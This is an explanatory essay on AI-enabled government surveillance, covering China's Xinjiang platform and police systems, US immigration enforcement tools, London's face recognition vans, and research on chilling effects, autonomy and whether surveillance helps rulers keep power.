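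Other kinds of recognition fill some of the gaps. Gait recognition compares how people walk, so it can work at a distance or when someone's face is covered, but a heavy bag, different shoes or a new camera angle can cause errors. Number plates are much easier to read, but they identify the car and not the driver. Background noise, poor phone lines and, increasingly, AI imitations can make voice recognition less reliable. A system that combines several of these methods can be more reliable than any one of them if they do not all fail for the same reason.

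### A list of likely protesters

Cameras can help identify people who went to a march, and a language model can be used to try to predict who will go to the next one. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives the hypothetical example of an analyst asking a model who is likely to join a protest against ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, or to organise an anti-abortion rally. Suppose a police force makes such a list using only lawful public posts, and nobody on it has broken any law. Which step, if any, wrongs the people listed?

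Reading people's public posts does not seem to wrong them. People who post in public invite strangers to read, and a neighbour who sees that someone has shared a poster for a march and concludes that she will go does nothing wrong. A defender of using a model to list likely marchers could say that the model does what the neighbour did, many times over. One objection is that people who post assume that their readers will be few and forgetful, and that nobody will compare a remark from years ago with one from last week. But people can be mistaken about this without anyone having wronged them. A journalist who collects a politician's old posts, for example, does not wrong the politician.

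Identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account is harder to defend, because that person chose not to use their name and the police have uncovered it without suspecting them of anything.

Political parties commonly guess at people's politics to decide whose doors to knock on, and most voters find this annoying at worst. When a state uses a model to list people by their inferred politics, it may list many of them wrongly, because even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when it searches a large population for a rare view. The people it lists correctly may have more to fear, even though they can't object that the model got them wrong.

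The police differ from the neighbour largely in what they use the names for. To plan road closures and staffing, the police need to know roughly how many people will come, and a model can estimate that without naming anyone. If they are worried about violence, they can look for people who have threatened it, which is targeted surveillance and should produce a far shorter list. A list of people who will probably do something lawful is useful mainly for treating them differently because of it. So there is a good case that the police wrong these people by compiling the list, even before an officer visits anyone.

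The consequences of being flagged can make the original wrong much worse. Just Security mentions watchlists that are almost impossible to challenge, extra scrutiny at the border and visits from the police. It adds that analysts may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than blame for acting on a false one, which gives them a reason to pass on doubtful names.

Most people on the list would not know it existed, so they could not be confident that nobody would ever misuse it. This makes it less persuasive to object that a list nobody uses harms nobody, and that the only wrong is in misusing it.

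## How governments already use AI to watch people

Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live, have worked from lists of people whom software flagged as suspicious. A leaked document shows how many names the software produced in one week and what happened to those people. Such direct evidence is rare, and most of what outsiders know about other systems comes from purchase documents, official statements, journalism and vendors' advertising. Purchase documents and advertising show what an agency wanted or a company hopes to sell, but neither proves that the police use the product every day.

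### Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combined records from cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and home visits. When something matched its rules for suspicious behaviour, it sent an officer an instruction to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app for a 2019 report and found that grounds for suspicion included using a lot of electricity, avoiding the neighbours and having certain foreign messaging apps.

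Rules like these don't need advanced AI. Machine learning contributed more to collecting data, by reading faces and number plates to record people's movements automatically. The platform still took a lot of labour, because officials typed in much of the data and made the visits.

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of classified Chinese documents. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two in three, to re-education camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of the platform misidentified some people or wrongly classified them as high risk. The police had orders to follow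 the platform unquestioningly, so a software error could put someone in a camp.

### Chinese policing and language models

Elsewhere in China, the police had plenty of data but kept it in separate places. *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, from the newsletter netaskari, describes a 2017 push to get provincial police bureaus to merge their databases. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but still has not unified the bureaucracy that does the work. They regard AI as a workaround and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. One plausible weakness is that leaders could have plenty of reports and still misread the country, as East Germany's leaders did.

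"City brains" are one attempt to bring the data together. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and Western journalists reported in 2021 that it had at least 290,000 cameras. Ryan and colleagues found a 2023 procurement document in which a town in the district asked for software to spot illegally parked cars, monitor crowds and raise an alarm, without specifying what kind of crowd should trigger one. A police ministry newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The ministry chose this example, so it presumably shows the system at its best.

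Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1 language model to its city brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that these uses of generative AI are at a fairly early stage. DeepSeek had just become famous, so local officials had an obvious reason to advertise their use of it.

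Planned and advertised surveillance systems go further than those confirmed to be in use. *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Wang, 2025) reports from a Beijing conference where companies advertised AI for policing. *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, 2026) describes a patent for a system that would alert the police as an incident began to develop and would learn from the incidents it missed. Police-linked researchers have also built tools for a purpose few people would object to, sorting illegal material on the dark web, according to *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026).

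Better evidence of use comes from Zhangjiakou, a city north-west of Beijing. CNA's *紐時：中國設平台監控外籍人士 臉孔辨識系統追蹤動態* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation of a police platform there that used face recognition to track foreigners, including journalists and students. A former foreign correspondent supplied the material. According to Madsen's *Kinas overvågning afsløret* (2026), the records included passport numbers, hospital visits, religion and hotel stays, and a journalist found his own picture among them. The platform put all this information in one place, including some that a hotel or hospital would have had anyway. Feng and Tatlow's *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (2026) describes other documents, from Jinan University in Guangzhou, that concern a database for monitoring Chinese people abroad.

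OpenAI has seen some of the planning for government surveillance because officials and contractors used ChatGPT to draft documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI banned both accounts but could not confirm that any government body had used either tool.

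In a later case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on campaigns against dissidents. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and the use of locally run open-weight models to monitor and profile people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) matched some of the harassment to real posts online, but could not verify which models the teams had used. OpenAI competes with the developers of those models and presents its findings as part of a case for "democratic AI", so it is not a neutral source. The status reports still suggest that this work takes hundreds of people, even with AI.

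### Censors and courts

AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job adverts from 2025 and found that companies were still hiring human reviewers to deal with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. The usual pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Many of the adverts also asked reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it, which may eventually reduce the need for reviewers.

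Private companies do most of this work because the law makes them police their own users. Tencent and Baidu also sell moderation software to smaller companies. Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases.

In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce a new Chinese law so broad that it forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. But the software is weaker in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues find that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot yet monitor languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan effectively, and the state is paying for models that can.

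In Shanghai, iFlyTek, a company that began in voice recognition, built the "206 System" to combine data from the police, prosecutors and courts. The system checks evidence and advises on whether to arrest suspects. Two academics with inside access found that decisions about detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave the defence only the final recommendation, not the data or the accuracy figures. With a newer Shanghai system, a prosecutor who wants to depart from the model's recommendation must explain why and complete an approval form, so agreeing with it is less work.

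Some of these functions, such as checking whether evidence is complete, could make justice fairer. But Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7 per cent of defendants, so defendants had little chance of acquittal even without AI. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI mostly worsens existing threats to defendants.

### The "social credit" score

In China, "social credit" covers a loose collection of official records and blacklists, many of them about whether companies obey regulations. It does not include a national score for every citizen, though many accounts of Chinese surveillance describe one that AI calculates from people's purchases, friendships and traffic offences. The best-known blacklist names people who have not complied with court judgments, often by failing to pay a debt, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Courts put people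 on this list, and AI plays little part in it.

The social credit myth probably grew because people confused the blacklists with the points schemes that some cities tried for residents and with Sesame Credit, a private score offered by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. The mistake persists in academic work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives social credit as an example of a mass surveillance AI system that scores behaviour. The blacklists can be harsh, but police platforms like the one in Zhangjiakou are much closer to what people fear.

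### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration officers get much of their data from companies and other government departments. Palantir, an American software company, sells them tools to combine and search it. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ordered a system called ImmigrationOS for about $30 million. According to the contract records, it should help select people to arrest and track who has left the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps potential deportation targets, with a file on each and a score for how reliable their address is. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI uses also includes a Palantir tool that summarises and translates tips from the public.

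Officers also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs. 404 Media revealed it in 2025 using leaked emails, and the department later confirmed it in its list. The site also reported that the app once gave two different names for the same woman.

Some of the location data comes from ordinary apps, such as weather apps and games, which may collect it to sell advertising. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration agencies had bought phone locations from a broker called Venntel. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that the department's agencies had not followed their own privacy rules when using such data.

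AI may also influence who can stay in a country. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, cites a 2025 press report on "Catch and Revoke", a programme that used AI to help review the social media accounts of foreign students.

### Flock's cameras

Flock Safety sells police forces, businesses and residents' associations cameras that read number plates. The software also records a vehicle's make, colour and features such as roof racks, so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate. Many police forces share access to their cameras, which lets an officer in one state search for a car in another.

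Cavedon and Bondank (2026) warn in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock's camera network can track dissenters. Search logs are firmer evidence of how police use it. Logs that 404 Media obtained in 2025 showed that local and state officers had made more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies or for immigration purposes, although ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. That year a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents published later showed that his office had opened a death investigation.

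Officers must enter a reason for each search, which creates these logs. The logs make abuse easier to discover afterwards, but do little to stop a search if nobody checks the reason first. Sania and colleagues compared Flock with five other systems in countries including Britain, Russia and China. They found that human oversight could fail in democracies as well as autocracies when users complied poorly with the rules.

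### Britain

London's Metropolitan Police puts live face recognition cameras on vans. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it matches. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched were black.

That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. The task is much easier than finding unknown plotters, because the police already have a photograph of the person they want and can check someone's identity on the spot. The count doesn't include wanted people whom the cameras missed. A low error rate also doesn't settle whether the police should scan three million people to make 962 arrests.

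Britain's intelligence agencies disclose much less. Privacy International had to infer what they do from leaked documents, tenders and public statements. The former heads of MI6 and the CIA have said that their agencies use AI to summarise material and pick out important information from large amounts of data. Privacy International thinks the British agencies can probably also analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. These uses are technically plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker. The British government has also allocated £330 million over four years to an investment fund for security technology, which may include AI, but this shows only intent, not which systems the agencies have.

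### Iran and Mali

Iran has used surveillance technology to enforce its rules on women's dress. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that an app called Nazer let the police and approved members of the public report women for not wearing a headscarf in a car. They entered the place, time and number plate, and the car's owner could then receive a text message threatening to impound it. The mission also described the use of drones to monitor public places and face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university. Nazer relies on people to notice the woman and enter the plate, so it is more like the Stasi's use of informants than like face recognition.

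A government may need very few people to build a surveillance system with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), this misuse included surveillance by people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to create a system for collecting mobile phone data. Running the system and acting on the data may take many more people.

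### Who buys Chinese face recognition

Governments can also buy finished systems, and China is a leading seller. The economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors collected data on 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI abroad, to a total of 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the face recognition deals, and American companies made 128. Beraja reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy AI from China.

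The study found no such pattern in purchases of American AI or of other advanced Chinese products, so a general preference for Chinese goods seems unlikely to explain it. These governments were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but this doesn't show whether the AI then helped them stay in power. Counting deals has limits because a small trial counts as much as a national network, secret sales are missing, and a signed contract doesn't prove that the cameras work.

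Police contracts may have helped China's face recognition firms become so competitive. In another study, Beraja and two colleagues identified 7,837 of these firms and 10,677 AI contracts from public security bodies. Firms whose first police contract came from an area with many advanced cameras released about two more commercial products over three years than firms whose first contract came from an area with few. This is probably because firms could train their software on police footage and then use what they learned in products for shops and offices.

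### Effects on crime

Ordinary cameras seem to reduce some crime. Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The drop was largest in car parks, and violent crime did not fall significantly. Crime fell more where staff actively watched the screens than where cameras only recorded. AI could make active watching much cheaper, so it might extend that benefit, but most of the studies predate such systems.

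The evidence on face recognition is thinner but somewhat encouraging. Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020, comparing changes in crime as police forces adopted the technology at different times. They found lower rates of serious violence and homicide after adoption, without larger racial disparities in arrests for violence. This method is more informative than comparing cities at a single date, but it cannot fully separate the effect of face recognition from that of other changes a force may make in the same year, such as hiring detectives or changing tactics.

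London's 962 arrests show that the cameras find wanted people, some of whom may be dangerous, but not how many of those people officers would have found anyway, or whether the same officers could have prevented more crime doing something else. A fairer test would randomly assign van deployments among similar areas and days, then compare crime and officer hours.

Vendors' figures need the most caution. Flock said in 2024 that its technology helped solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States, but an academic who had overseen the study behind that figure later told 404 Media that he had concerns about the study. Even if officers used Flock in that many solved cases, they might have solved some without it.

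## What surveillance does to personal autonomy

London's police vans scanned more than three million faces in a year, and nothing happened to almost everyone who walked past them. Whether those people lost anything depends partly on what autonomy is. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) defines it as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, with their own motivations and without external control. Surveillance could damage it by interfering with what people do, putting them in someone else's power, or distorting how they form their views.

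### Interference, domination and independent thought

Interference means removing an option a person would otherwise have, as when a police officer turns back a marcher or a court stops a debtor from buying a train ticket. Watching someone removes very few options by itself. If interference were the only threat to autonomy, surveillance would matter mainly because it helps officials find people to interfere with, and a system that never led to action would be harmless.

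In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else has an unchecked power to interfere with them, even if nobody ever uses it. He calls this domination. One of his examples is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has good reason to flatter him and keep awkward opinions to himself. An official who can read anyone's messages, and act on them without answering to a court or to voters, has a similar power even over people whose messages he never opens. Pettit later proposed, as a rough test of freedom, that people should be able to look each other in the eye without fear or deference, which is hard when one of them may have read the other's search history.

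Surveillance can also affect what people come to believe. The legal scholar Neil Richards uses the term "intellectual privacy" for the freedom to read, think and communicate in private, and considers it essential to self-government (Penney 2016, *Chilling Effects*). Someone deciding whether they believe in God, or whether their country's war is just, will probably try out several ideas and drop most of them. Julie Cohen, another legal scholar, argues that people develop a self through this kind of experimenting, rather than starting with a finished one that privacy merely hides, and that constant monitoring nudges the experiments towards the bland and the mainstream. This harm is easy to overlook because people seldom notice the absence of opinions they might otherwise have formed.

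### The panopticon

In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published his design for the panopticon, a circular prison with cells around the edge and an inspector's tower in the middle. Blinds on the tower stop the prisoners from telling whether the inspector is watching, so they have to behave as if he always is. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), used the panopticon as a model of how power works in modern schools, factories and hospitals. People who may be watched at any moment start to police themselves, so the prisoners would behave even if the tower were empty.

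*Occluded Oculus* (2026) argues that people under constant scrutiny by AI regulate their own behavior even when they don't fear direct punishment, and that they take the monitoring as a sign of distrust. It adds that they have another reason to be anxious, because the software may misread their emotions.

The comparison with Bentham's panopticon has two limits. Bentham relied on prisoners not knowing when they were being watched, because nobody could afford an inspector for every cell. A government that can afford to have a model read every text message in the country has much less need for that uncertainty. The panopticon also works only on prisoners who know they might be watched. The NSA kept its programmes secret, so they can hardly have changed how most Americans behaved before 2013.

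### Harmless watchers

Suppose an intelligence officer secretly reads a woman's diary through her laptop for years, but never tells anyone or acts on it. He hasn't stopped her from doing anything, and because she doesn't know about him, she writes as freely as before. If he could use the diary against her and get away with it, he dominates her. But if he can't, because he is bedridden and has nobody to tell, he doesn't dominate her. Most people would still say he has wronged her, perhaps because she had decided who would read her diary and he overrode that decision. Or perhaps some of what is wrong with spying is closer to disrespect and has little to do with autonomy. If so, a government could not justify secret surveillance just by showing that it left everyone's autonomy intact.

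Surveillance is harder to object to when the watcher is benevolent. A government might read everyone's messages only to help people, for example by sending an ambulance to someone who has written a suicide note. Pettit would say that its citizens still depend on its goodwill, as a slave depends on his master's. Krook makes a similar comparison with slavery when discussing a future AI that runs people's lives well, and holds that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. But part of Krook's case is that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. This is weaker than Pettit's argument because it fails if some of them are happy, whereas Pettit can call a slave unfree even if he is content.

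Some of Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They argue that if a kind government is almost certain to stay kind, its citizens have lost almost no freedom. A government's good record should therefore reassure these critics more than it reassures Pettit. Pettit holds that a government does not dominate its citizens if they can effectively control what it does, for example through courts and elections. The same would apply to its surveillance.

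Even good legal controls on surveillance might not protect people's thinking. Someone who knows that a stranger reads everything they write may start writing what that stranger would like to read, even if the stranger is kind.

### When only a machine reads

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended the NSA's data collection in the Washington Post in 2005. He argued that computers sift the data first, and that this cannot invade privacy because a computer is not sentient. He said the sifting even protects privacy, because it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

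He was right that being read by software need not feel like an intrusion, since few people mind a spam filter reading all their email. But a spam filter works for the person whose mail it reads. An intelligence agency's software picks out people for officials to look at, so what it finds in a message can determine whether someone gets a visit from the police. The people it doesn't pick out are still in the power of whoever can change the search. If the agency keeps their messages, it can search them again next year for something that nobody cares about today. Having software read messages instead of people therefore does little to reduce domination unless something prevents people from reading them later.

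Posner also had simpler software in mind, which looked for things like names and phone numbers. A language model can summarise what someone believes and who their friends are, and an official who reads the summary learns much of what he would have learned from the messages. If software also makes the decision, for example to freeze a bank account, it can interfere with someone's life without any human having read the messages. Posner's argument works best for a system that immediately discards nearly everything it reads, which the NSA's system did not do.

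### After Snowden

Chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist of things that people didn't say or do. Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of them, admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". The Snowden revelations of June 2013 gave researchers a better chance to measure them than most events do, because millions of people suddenly learned about surveillance that was already happening.

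Penney compared traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, before and after the Snowden revelations. He chose the articles using terrorism-related keywords from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data covered more than 81 million page views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the revelations.

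Because a simple average can mislead, Penney also fitted a trend line to the months on each side of June 2013 and measured the break between the two lines. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by just under 25 per cent. Their monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the revelations, and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

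He then compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less sensitive subjects:

| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views, June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 25% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 7% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The size of the chilling effect depends on what the terrorism articles are compared with. Their traffic fell by 10 percentage points more than traffic to Wikipedia as a whole, but by 23 points more than traffic to the infrastructure articles. The result for the security agencies also depends on a statistical correction. The table's figures for terrorism and security are corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last. Without that correction, traffic fell by 26 per cent for terrorism and 19 per cent for security,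 a much smaller gap than in the table.

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, in which case part of the fall was interest returning to normal. The study is still decent evidence that some people avoided these articles, but how many did so is very debatable.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked at Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. Penney reports that they found a 5 per cent fall in searches for sensitive terms, while one version of their paper gives roughly 10 per cent for the terms most likely to get someone into trouble with the government. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) saw a small but definite change in the United States and not elsewhere, and called some news reports that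 Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as those about gender reassignment, though users abroad did. This suggests that the Americans were worried about their government and not about privacy in general.

### Reminding people that they are watched

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other news. In 2015 Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor, reminded about half of a group of 255 Americans that the NSA monitors what people do online. She then showed the whole group an invented Facebook post about air strikes against Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, like it or share it. The reminder made no difference overall, but it made people who thought surveillance was justified less willing to speak the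 further they believed their opinion was from the majority's. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports a similar but weaker pattern among people who merely tolerated surveillance.

That result is fragile. It depends on a combination of three factors in a small sample. Half the participants had already seen the reminder when Stoycheff asked whether surveillance was justified, which could have influenced their answers. She also measured what people said they would do about a made-up post.

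*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2025) reports a larger experiment in Kazakhstan, where the government once made people install software that let it decrypt their internet traffic. In November 2023, Karpa asked 5,025 people there whether three things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's war in Ukraine. Some participants first read that the government might be able to see what they did online. This raised the share who preferred not to answer by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week.

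Most of the increase came from the question about protest. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else, perhaps because the first group knew better which opinions were dangerous. Karpa told another group that encryption protected their answers. This made no measurable difference, possibly because they did not believe it.

The 3.3-point difference probably understates the effect of surveillance in Kazakhstan, because the experiment compared people who had just read a reminder with people who had not but who lived in the same country and knew roughly what its government could do. Between 29 and 32 per cent of the group without the reminder declined to answer each political question. Some were surely cautious and others had no opinion, but the experiment cannot show how many did so for each reason.

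Interviews are better at showing what such caution is like. Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists and journalists, about living with state surveillance. The interviewees described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met and trusted. Such mistrust also makes it hard for people to organise anything together. But the interviewees had good reason to fear the state, so their accounts cannot show how common such caution is among everyone else.

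### Human and machine watchers

In four experiments, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people minded being monitored by software more than by a person. We might expect the opposite if Posner was right that software does not intrude as a person does. In one experiment, 157 students joined a video call to think up ideas for a theme park, believing that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them. After three minutes, the monitor told them they weren't producing enough. The "AI" was an account that the researchers had set up. In a later task on their own, students who thought an AI was watching produced 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. About 31 per cent of the students with the supposed AI monitor criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent of those with a human monitor.

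The researchers repeated this with 117 people and made the two conditions more alike. The gap in ideas narrowed, but people with the AI monitor still produced fewer (6.2 against 7.7) and rated their autonomy lower (3.9 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect software to miss the context of what they do, and so feel they must behave in ways it cannot misread. They quote a student from an earlier report on automated exam monitoring who described trying to sit "like a mannequin". But lower autonomy did not statistically explain the drop in ideas, so something else may have caused it.

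In five experiments, Raveendhran and Fast's *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021) had found the opposite, that participants accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because it felt less judgmental. The purpose of the monitoring may explain the difference. In Schlund and Zitek's last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where the employer analysed their calls. When the employer used the analysis to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm (2.5) than under a person (2.9). When the employer used it only to give them helpful feedback, the figures were 3.2 under an algorithm and 3.0 under a person, a difference small enough to be chance.

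*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues from a survey of online workers that stripping away context is an overlooked influence on whether people comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it.

Government surveillance usually resembles evaluation more than coaching, so Schlund and Zitek's results are probably the better guide to it. But all their participants were monitored by one of two watchers, so the experiments don't show how being watched differs from being left alone. A bad grade from a theme-park monitor is also much less serious than a visit by the police.

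### Do the effects last?

Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says the dip in Google searches lasted only a few months. The Wikipedia articles Penney studied were still losing readers after 14 months, when his data ended. People may stop worrying once a scandal leaves the news, or they may get so used to avoiding certain subjects that avoidance becomes normal. The two would look much the same in the data. Comparing behaviour before and after a scandal cannot reveal much about people who have never known life without monitoring.

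Some studies find no chilling effect. Penney mentions an experiment in which the risk of embarrassing behaviour being exposed online did not change what people did. In an American survey from 2003, people with minority opinions who thought the government was monitoring them were more politically active online, though activists may be quicker to suspect monitoring. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study of protest in China, suggests that results conflict partly because researchers group different technologies together. It argues that visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move elsewhere, while face recognition helps the authorities act against organisers early.

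Many people also welcome being monitored, or at least accept it. Karpa cites the World Values Survey, in which 61 per cent of people in China and 32 per cent in Kazakhstan said that their government should definitely or probably have the right to monitor everything exchanged on the internet. This approval deserves some weight, since feeling safer walking home past a camera is a real benefit. But people can approve of surveillance and still censor themselves, and in China both seem to be common. Karpa suggests that approval may partly be a way of coping with something people cannot avoid. People in a country with a lot of surveillance may also find it hard to tell a pollster that they oppose it.

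The evidence suggests that news or reminders of surveillance lead a minority of people to avoid sensitive subjects for a while. Even a small effect can matter if it falls mainly on people with unusual opinions or good information. Nearly all the evidence concerns people who were told about surveillance rather than punished, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if automated systems regularly acted on what they read.

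### "I have nothing to hide"

A common defense of surveillance is that it threatens only people who are doing something wrong. A more careful version is that most people lose very little when an agency processes their data, while everyone gains a lot if doing so prevents an attack.

In a 2007 article, the legal scholar Daniel Solove disputed the claim that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear from surveillance. He argued that it mistakes privacy for the concealment of bad deeds, when people also have good reason to conceal innocent facts that others could use against them. He thought Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what he is accused of, described the danger better than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An agency can harm a person with nothing to hide by keeping a file that the person cannot see or correct, using it for something other than its original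 purpose, or drawing a false conclusion from true facts.

Solove's answer defeats the simple version of the "nothing to hide" argument but does not settle the careful version, because a small risk of a Kafkaesque mistake could still be worth taking to prevent a massacre. Whether it is depends on how well the surveillance works and how often it goes wrong. Solove mostly favours supervising surveillance over abolishing it. The argument also has a flaw that no figures can fix, which is that people who say they have nothing to hide can speak only for themselves, and not for a journalist's source or a woman hiding from a violent husband.

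Stoycheff's experiment measured support for surveillance partly by whether participants agreed that "I have nothing to hide." The magazine Reason (2016) reported that these supporters held back minority opinions most. They may have had nothing to hide partly because they kept such opinions to themselves.

### Breaking rules and changing them

In Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Schneier and Penney imagine AI enforcing every rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, but with instant penalties, such as an on-the-spot fine for dropping litter. Some people like this idea. Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, as saying that citizens "will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting".

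They worry that best behaviour means obeying the rules as they stand. They point out that same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis were once illegal and widely thought immoral. Many people came to accept them before the law changed. For that to happen, some people had to break the law and show others that nothing terrible followed. Perfect enforcement would have stopped them, and the majority might never have had a reason to change its mind.

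The claim that surveillance affects how morality changes over decades does not depend on the modest effects that researchers have measured. Perfect detection could stop people from experimenting even if none of them felt deterred beforehand, because the state would catch them the first time. But no study lasting a few months could test this claim.

One reply is that strict enforcement can speed up reform. If the police caught every driver who broke the speed limit, voters would soon demand higher limits. Something like this happened in Britain, where the 1954 trial of Lord Montagu and two other men for homosexual offences caused public unease and helped prompt a government inquiry. In 1957 the inquiry recommended legalising private sex between men, and Parliament did so for England and Wales ten years later.

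But gay men, unlike drivers, were a small and despised minority, and such a group cannot count on voters to object when the police catch all of its members. The trial caused unease partly because it seemed arbitrary to ruin three men for what many others were quietly doing. Most of those others were never caught, so they could go on meeting, living together and becoming known to friends and relatives, some of whom later supported changing the law.

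People can change a law without breaking it, by arguing against it, moving somewhere with different rules or pointing to a country that has already changed. Schneier and Penney therefore overstate their case when they say that social progress becomes impossible to the extent that surveillance chills such experiments. Much rule-breaking also leads to no progress. Better detection of drink-driving or domestic violence protects people and may help turn opinion against both. Their argument is strongest for acts that harm nobody else, where the main evidence that a ban is mistaken comes from the lives of people who break it.

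## Whether AI surveillance helps rulers keep power

### The ruler's information problem

When people hide their opinions from a government they fear, it doesn't know what they think. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had assembled to support him. The crowd jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

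The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure. Surveillance could ease this problem by letting a ruler read private messages instead of relying on what people say in public, but people who know he reads their messages may be no franker in them. AI can also infer opinions from things people don't think to hide, such as the adverts they see, though it makes many mistakes.

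For surveillance to help a ruler keep power, he also has to believe what he learns from it. According to a summary by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Martin Dimitrov's book *Dictatorship and Information* argues that communist regimes were good at measuring discontent through the party, the secret police and confidential journalism. East Germany's leaders, however, largely ignored the information they received.

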